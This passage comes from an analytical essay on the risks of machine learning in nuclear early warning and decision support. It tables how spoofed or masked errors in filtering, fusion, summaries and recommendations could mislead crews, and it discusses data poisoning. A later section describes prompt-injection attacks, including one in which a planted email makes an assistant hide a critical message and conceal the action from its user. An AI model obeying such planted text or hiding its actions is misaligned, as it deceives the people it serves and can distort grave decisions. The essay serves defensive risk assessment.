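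Officers would also need to know what it means when a channel reports no missile. An empty radar display is strong evidence against an alert if the radar has searched the right area, but no evidence if the radar cannot yet see the missile. If the display looks the same in both cases, a crew could dismiss a real attack in its first minutes, or keep believing a false one after the radar should have seen it. A separate radar display should therefore show whether the predicted path has come into view and, if not, when it will, and should calculate that time without the fusion program.

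## Which advisory functions leave a manipulated error harmless

Keeping radar and infrared reports separate takes people, equipment and minutes, and not every use of machine learning needs that much protection. A manipulated forecast of when a cooling pump will wear out is a much smaller problem than a manipulated missile count. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a workshop where 30 people from government, universities and think tanks discussed which uses carry the most risk. Presenters at the workshop were more worried about machine outputs that support a rapid decision and that nobody can validate than about outputs a person can validate without time pressure.

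This is a good starting point, but it leaves gaps. Participants also classed early warning as a low-stakes use, apparently thinking of older rule-based software, though a missile alert leaves less time for validation than almost any other output. It is also impossible to validate a track that a filter has already removed. The participants knew of no agreed process or metrics for judging a proposed use.

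### Four questions for any function

The workshop's finding and the conditions for human review suggest four questions:

1. Can the output remove anything from view?
2. Can a person check it against independent evidence in the time available?
3. Can people undo what they do because of it?
4. Can it move forces or attention before anyone checks it?

A manipulated error is close to harmless if the four answers are no, yes, yes and no. Being able to undo a mistake matters mainly when the check fails or comes late. It helps little if the function can hide a launch, because the officers would have made no decision to reverse.

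Whether a manipulated error is harmless depends on how people use the software as well as on what it does. A program that identifies missile types is low-risk when an analyst runs it on last year's recordings but high-risk when its answer goes straight to an air defence battery. A function judged harmless should also be harmless in a crisis, since an attacker can choose when to cause the error. Judging functions this way could help define the "informing" half of the American pledge to keep a human in the loop, which Strategic Command repeated in 2025 testimony quoted by Hays.

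The table applies the questions to ten functions. Its answers are inferences from how each function works, because most of the functions seem to have no public tests under attack.

| Function | Can it remove anything from view? | Can people check it in time? | Can they undo the result? | Can it move forces or attention first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | No, if routine inspections continue | Yes, by inspecting the part | Usually, within days or weeks | Only slowly |
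| Training simulation | Yes, by leaving out kinds of event | Partly, as few real cases exist | Slowly, because habits last | No, if kept off live displays |
| After-event analysis | No, if the recordings survive | Yes | Yes, unless the results retrain other software | No |
| Sensor health monitoring | Yes, if a fault report shuts off a sensor | Often, by calling the site | Perhaps not before a missile lands | Yes |
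| False-track labelling | No, unless crews skip low scores | Yes, if the measurements are on screen | Yes, until a report goes out | Attention |
| False-track filtering | Yes | Only if another source reports the event | Only if someone discovers the error early | Attention |
| Missile typing | No | Partly, as the flight continues | Partly | Yes |
| Sensor fusion | Yes, by merging or rejecting reports | Only with separate channels | Partly | Yes |
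| Intelligence summaries | Yes, by omission | In calm periods | Partly, because beliefs linger | Yes |
| Recommended responses | Yes, by leaving out options | Rarely | Not after a launch | Yes |

The next table gives the worst error of each kind. If a function doesn't issue alerts, the spoofed error is a false report and the masked error is a missing or falsely reassuring report.

| Function | Worst spoofed error | Worst masked error |
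|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | False wear reports put several radars out of service at once | Real wear goes unnoticed until a sensor fails in a crisis |
| Training simulation | Crews learn to believe a pattern that an attacker can produce | Crews learn to dismiss a pattern that a real attack would produce |
| After-event analysis | A harmless event enters the record as a foreign launch | A deception enters the record as a technical fault |
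| Sensor health monitoring | A fault report silences the radar that would have exposed a false alert | A fault report discredits the only sensor that detected a real launch |
| False-track labelling | Sunlight carries the label "missile" | A missile carries the label "sunlight" |
| False-track filtering | A false track gains credibility by surviving the filter | A real launch never reaches the screen |
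| Missile typing | A short-range missile appears to be an intercontinental one | An intercontinental missile appears to be a short-range one or a space rocket |
| Sensor fusion | Conflicting reports become one confirmed attack | A true report disappears as a duplicate or decoy |
| Intelligence summaries | False signs of preparation make a later alert believable | Real signs of preparation are missing |
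| Recommended responses | Leaders accept advice to launch at an imaginary attack | Leaders accept advice to wait while their options expire |

### Maintenance, records and exercises

Maintenance comes closest to being a function where a manipulated error is harmless. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that using AI for maintenance carried little risk, and even that AI could improve the safety of the arsenal. A technician who doubts a forecast can open the equipment and measure the part, usually with days to spare.

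The main exception is a false fault report about equipment that has no substitute. Early-warning radars stand at only a handful of sites, so shutting one down for repairs could leave part of the sky without a second kind of sensor. An attacker might use a false maintenance forecast to remove the radar that would expose a spoofed infrared alert. Requiring a technician to confirm a fault before anyone takes a sensor offline, and having commanders limit how many can be down at once, would prevent most of this harm. To guard against forecasts that hide wear, the software could be allowed to add inspections but not to cancel scheduled ones. That rule would give up one of the main savings such software offers, which comes from skipping unnecessary inspections.

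Logistics errors are harder to spot from one place. Software that sends spare parts to the wrong bases may do no visible damage until a crisis, when moving them would take too long. Regular physical counts would catch this, and most armed forces presumably do them already.

After-event analysis also looks safe, provided that people check any training labels drawn from it before retraining a warning system on them. Analysts have time, the original recordings and the knowledge of whether a missile landed. By the Space Force's figures there are only about five real events a month, so people could examine every event that the software classifies as real, plus a sample of the rest. If engineers used the software's conclusions as labels without checking them, a later false-track filter would be trained on any that had been manipulated. This would be a form of data poisoning, in which an attacker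 corrupts the examples that a model learns from.

Training simulation is less safe than it looks. The Federation of American Scientists reports that training and war-gaming might be "ripe for the use of AI", including language models, but that the risks are poorly understood. In a background paper for the workshop, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute raises the possibility of a language model inventing nuclear crises, because real ones are so rare, and then learning from them. An error in those invented crises would then affect the model's later advice as well as the people who trained on them.

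An attacker could poison exercises for human crews in a similar way. If a launch signal accompanied by a certain communications failure turned out to be harmless in every exercise, crews would learn to relax when they saw that combination, and the attacker could reproduce it during a real launch. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried this. But in the simulated Korean crisis, seeing an adviser fail once changed how people responded to its next error, so a few staged rounds can alter behaviour, and exercises could presumably teach crews the wrong response.

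Instructors have time to look for such patterns. If half of all exercises end in an attack, the chance that none of the ten exercises containing a given feature does is only about 1 in 1,000. However, instructors would have to think of tabulating that feature, and across hundreds of features a few such patterns would occur by chance. It would be safer to have several people write the scenarios independently and let software vary the details. The exercise system also needs to be firmly separated from live displays, because in November 1979 a simulated attack appeared on them as if it were real.

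### When software reports that a sensor is broken

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, argues that AI could examine sensor readings for unusual patterns and tell operators when a warning comes from faulty equipment. This use is attractive because equipment faults have caused false alarms, including those in June 1980. It is also easy to mistake for maintenance, since both concern broken equipment.

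Sensor health monitoring affects the evidence officers use to check everything else. If software led a crew to believe that a working radar was broken, they could no longer use its empty display to rule out a spoofed alert. A false fault report could do as much damage during a real attack masked from infrared sensors, because an officer who saw a radar detection, no infrared detection and a message that the radar was malfunctioning would have good reason to stand down.

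A crew can check a fault report by calling the sensor's site, where radar operators could, for example, see whether the radar still detects satellites in known orbits. That may take only a few minutes, but restarting a sensor after a shutdown could take longer than a missile's flight. Health-monitoring software should therefore be able to attach a warning to a sensor's data but not hide the data or switch the sensor off. The officer can then weigh the sensor's report against the claim that the sensor is faulty.

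### Labels, filters, missile types and merged reports

A manipulated error in false-track labelling is harmless only if officers still look at the measurements behind a low score. How the label is displayed matters as well as how it is worded. In another background paper for the workshop, Jon Wolfsthal points out that a green box and a flashing red box convey very different urgency.

False-track filtering can cause harm because an attacker could mask a real missile by getting the filter to remove its track. The worst spoofing error is less obvious than this one. An attacker may design a false track to pass the filter, and if the filter has a good record, officers may take the fact that it kept the track as evidence that the track is real.

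A program that gets a missile's type wrong still reports the launch, but people may act on the wrong type before they can check it. The flight path eventually distinguishes a short-range missile from an intercontinental one, and radar may help, but forces in the field will often have responded by then. The flight path also doesn't show whether a missile carries a nuclear warhead. Aguirre notes that missiles with ambiguous payloads are becoming more common, and doubts that anyone would have time to verify an AI system's conclusions independently. Agahi suggests comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, which should help rule out fires and sunlight but is less effective against a state that has studied which signatures the archive contains. A typing program could reduce the harm by reporting "type uncertain" more readily, with the measurements attached, though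 theatre commanders might dislike waiting for a firmer answer.

Saltini and colleagues expect sensor fusion to reduce false positives, speed up the confirmation of threats and distinguish real warheads from decoys. An attacker who got the software to classify real warheads as decoys could make an attack look smaller without hiding any missile. Such an error can be harmless only if the officer sees what the software rejected, as well as the separate radar and infrared reports.

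### A second reader that can only add alerts

In one design, the existing system runs as before while a learned component reads the same raw data. The learned component can add alerts but cannot delete, downgrade or delay any that the existing system produces. If an attacker keeps the learned component from detecting a launch, the crew should be no worse off than before they had it.

That reasoning assumes that the crew's performance doesn't change. Suppose a crew working alone recognises 90 percent of launches, and the second reader catches 90 percent of the ones it misses. Together they find 99 percent. If the crew becomes less careful because it has help, and its rate falls to 80 percent, the pair still finds 98 percent, so the system would pass an ordinary test. But an attacker who blinds the second reader leaves only the crew's 80 percent, which is lower than the 90 percent it found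 before the system was installed.

These numbers are illustrative, but the breast-screening studies give some reason to expect such a decline. The armed forces could measure it by turning off the second reader in some exercises and recording what the crew finds alone. They could also have the crew judge each event before seeing the added alerts, but this would delay the alerts that matter most.

An attacker could instead make the second reader raise too many alerts. Crews might then respond more slowly, as the students in the joystick experiment did when their alarm sounded too often. A daily limit on added alerts, meant to prevent this, would in effect turn the second reader into a filter. The attacker could use up the limit with false alerts, and the second reader would then have to discard an alert about a real launch.

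It would be better to let a commander openly silence the second reader when its alerts become useless. The older system never depended on it, so the crew would lose only the extra protection, and everyone would know it was gone. An add-only reader is therefore one of the safer ways to use machine learning against missed launches. It protects less against spoofed alerts, because crews may still start engines in response to an alert it adds before anyone has checked it.

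### Instructions hidden in documents

Language models that summarise intelligence may also obey instructions contained in the documents they read, which security researchers call prompt injection. This can happen because a model receives its user's request and the documents as one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C writes that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data. The article's example is a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

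An attacker might not need access to a classified network to get a hidden instruction to the model. Intelligence services collect foreign documents, messages and web pages, some of them written by an adversary, so the service itself could feed the instruction to the model.

Ordinary users have already met this problem. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found fraudulent emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as people. In August 2026, Techdirt reported that a person suing without a lawyer had inserted hidden instructions into American court filings. Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned a year earlier that invisible text could bias an AI summary that a judge relied on. When lawyers tested hidden instructions of this kind, some models flagged them, but others did not.

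An AI system can notice that an input is suspicious and still act on it. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes giving two AI assistants an algebra quiz with five visible questions and a hidden sixth. Both recognised that something was odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 AI models with instructions planted in emails, web pages, code and other outside material. An attack usually counted as a success only if the model took a harmful action and concealed it in its final answer to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts for the most resistant model to 8.5 percent for the least resistant.

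In one of the scenarios, which closely resembles a masked alert, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. An instruction planted in a marketing message makes the assistant mark a critical deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, so the user has no reason to open the inbox.

The competition probably overstated the danger in one way, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A foreign intelligence service would rarely know so much about the software it was attacking. But successful attacks kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate as participants made more attempts, even against the stronger models. Having a second model check the first may not help much, because attacks that had beaten the most resistant model worked on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time.

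Newer models resist some attacks much better. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of attacks made directly through chat. Attacks placed in outside content succeeded 3.77 percent of the time on average. If each attempt independently had that chance, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts.

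Attackers are improving too. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and trained GPT-5.6 against it, making the model highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. In a replica of the public competition, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human participants, IT Brief UK reports. OpenAI has kept GPT-Red private, but a capable state could presumably build another automated attacker, and a model trained to resist one may not resist another.

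Results from other 2026 tests vary widely. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) studied instructions already present on real web pages. Smaller models followed them in up to 8 percent of trials when given the pages as plain text, and less often when the page's structure was preserved. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents, found that about 20 percent of attacked runs ended in compromise as judged by a language model, or 15 percent by simpler automatic checks. GPT-5 still completed the user's task in 94.3 percent of its attacked runs, so a completed task is poor evidence that no attack took place.

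*Hidden in Memory* (2026) is perhaps the most relevant to intelligence work, because it measured whether a hidden goal influenced a model's answers. The goal had much more influence when it was closely related to the user's question. In those cases, GPT-5.5 used it 54 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 used it 42 percent. Someone who wanted to distort a summary of missile activity would naturally plant text about missile activity. These rates may not hold for intelligence summaries, for which there seem to be no public tests, but they make it hard to treat the risk as remote.

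Even a model that ignored every hidden instruction would not be safe. 三村 (2026), in *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能*, describes 60 trials by the security company Forcepoint in which a fake email thread could put false amounts and dates into AI summaries. The thread contained no hidden text or commands to the software. The model repeated the false information in the messages. A hurried person might have made the same mistake, but someone reading the original emails could at least have asked whether the thread was genuine.

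A distorted summary could harm missile warning without producing an alert, by changing how likely an officer thinks an attack is before an alert arrives. At the detection and false-alert rates used earlier for a crisis without spoofing, an officer who put the chance of attack at one in 1,000 should regard an alert as about 50 percent likely to be genuine. If a false summary raised that estimate to one in 100, the same alert would seem 91 percent likely to be genuine. The officer would then be more willing to believe a spoofed alert, even though the attacker had not tampered with a sensor to change that estimate.

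Checking a summary means reading the originals. Forty reports of 300 words each would take about 48 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, longer than an intercontinental missile's flight. That is feasible for an analyst preparing a morning briefing but not for a warning crew. Linking each sentence to its source would make it faster to check what the summary includes, but would not reveal what it leaves out. David C recommends limiting what a model can do when it reads untrusted text, for example by denying it access to sensitive tools. This is sensible for software that takes actions but of limited use here, because the harm comes from the summary itself.

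### Advice on how to respond

Recommended responses do worst on the test. No sensor can confirm that retaliation is wise in the way that a radar can confirm whether a missile exists. A leader can only compare the recommendation with other people's judgement, and a launch is irreversible. The workshop's participants likewise put planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses. Some also worried that software meant to give leaders more time could instead encourage them to decide faster.

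A manipulated recommendation can do harm without proposing a launch. Advice to disperse bombers or move missile launchers may seem cautious, and commanders might follow it before the president joins the conference. The other side could then see real forces moving. An omitted option is harder to detect, because a president who receives three well-argued choices may not ask whether there was a fourth.

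The attacker may also be able to manipulate an earlier step. Saltini and colleagues describe warning, decision support and targeting as a continuous cycle. In their simplified example, the warning system detects a launch, decision-support software analyses where the missile is going, and targeting software quickly reorders the list of targets and other response options. If the launch were spoofed, every later step could work correctly and still produce dangerous advice. A person should therefore confirm the alert before it changes any target list, even one that is only advisory.

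*Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* (Calabria, 2026) warns of a coming crisis of overconfidence in nuclear affairs as the use of AI spreads. Researchers are beginning to examine the advice that models give. CSIS's *Nuclear Decisionmaking Benchmark*, for example, explores how leading models handle nuclear decisions. Good results on such tests would be reassuring about ordinary use, but a model that reasons well can still reach a disastrous conclusion from false data.

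### What refusing these functions would cost

The strongest objection to this test is that ordinary errors happen all the time, while nobody has shown that any state has tried to spoof a nuclear warning system. Agahi points out that sensors are collecting more data than analysts may be able to process in a crisis. A government that rejected every function with a bad answer in the table would certainly leave its crews with more false tracks, more undetected faults and less time to think, which could cause a disaster even without an attacker.

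The objection is strongest against a ban on false-track filtering. Without the filter, crews would handle about 173 more false tracks a day, or seven an hour, by the Space Force's figures. They already do this, so the extra work seems bearable for now. But newer sensors are producing more tracks, and ten times as many would mean about 72 an hour. At that rate, tired officers would probably miss real launches even if no attacker interfered, and some filtering would be less dangerous than none.

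Labelling could preserve much of the benefit in the meantime. Suppose an officer needs a minute to judge an unlabelled track and ten seconds to glance at one labelled as false. The 173 tracks would then take about 29 minutes a day instead of nearly three hours. A glance would catch fewer manipulated labels than a full minute's work, but it would catch some, whereas an officer cannot check a track that a filter has deleted. If the volume eventually makes a filter necessary, its designers could at least exempt tracks from known missile fields.

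The objection is right about maintenance, after-event analysis and sensor health monitoring. Refusing to use machine learning for these tasks would give up protection against the kinds of faults that have caused real alarms, and modest restrictions deal with most of the added risk. Instructors can likewise use machine-drafted training scenarios, as long as people write some of the exercises and review the rest.

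Banning fusion would also have serious drawbacks, and it would be better to fund separate radar and infrared displays beside the merged picture. Missile typing is useful enough to keep in theatre warning, where a late answer can lead to deaths, but a type that only software has assigned is a poor basis for strategic action.

Language models are harder to judge. Analysts have more documents than they can read, and a service that refused all machine summaries might miss a real sign of attack in the unread ones. A complete refusal is also unlikely, since Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon has already used AI to support intelligence analysis in its operations in Iran. David C advises that if a system "cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use case." The risk is probably tolerable in routine analysis, provided that analysts mark machine-written passages and read the originals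 behind any claim that would raise an alert level. It is probably too great in the few minutes after a missile alert, when a summary would also add little because the crew's main job is to judge what the sensors have detected.

Recommending responses is the easiest advisory function to withhold from machine learning, because doing so gives up little benefit in ordinary use. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the supposed gains in decision time have not been tested against simpler alternatives, such as changes in doctrine or organisation, and recommends making that comparison before adopting AI. Human planners can also prepare options years before a crisis, with time to debate each one. Software could help them at that stage, when people can still check its work and discard it.
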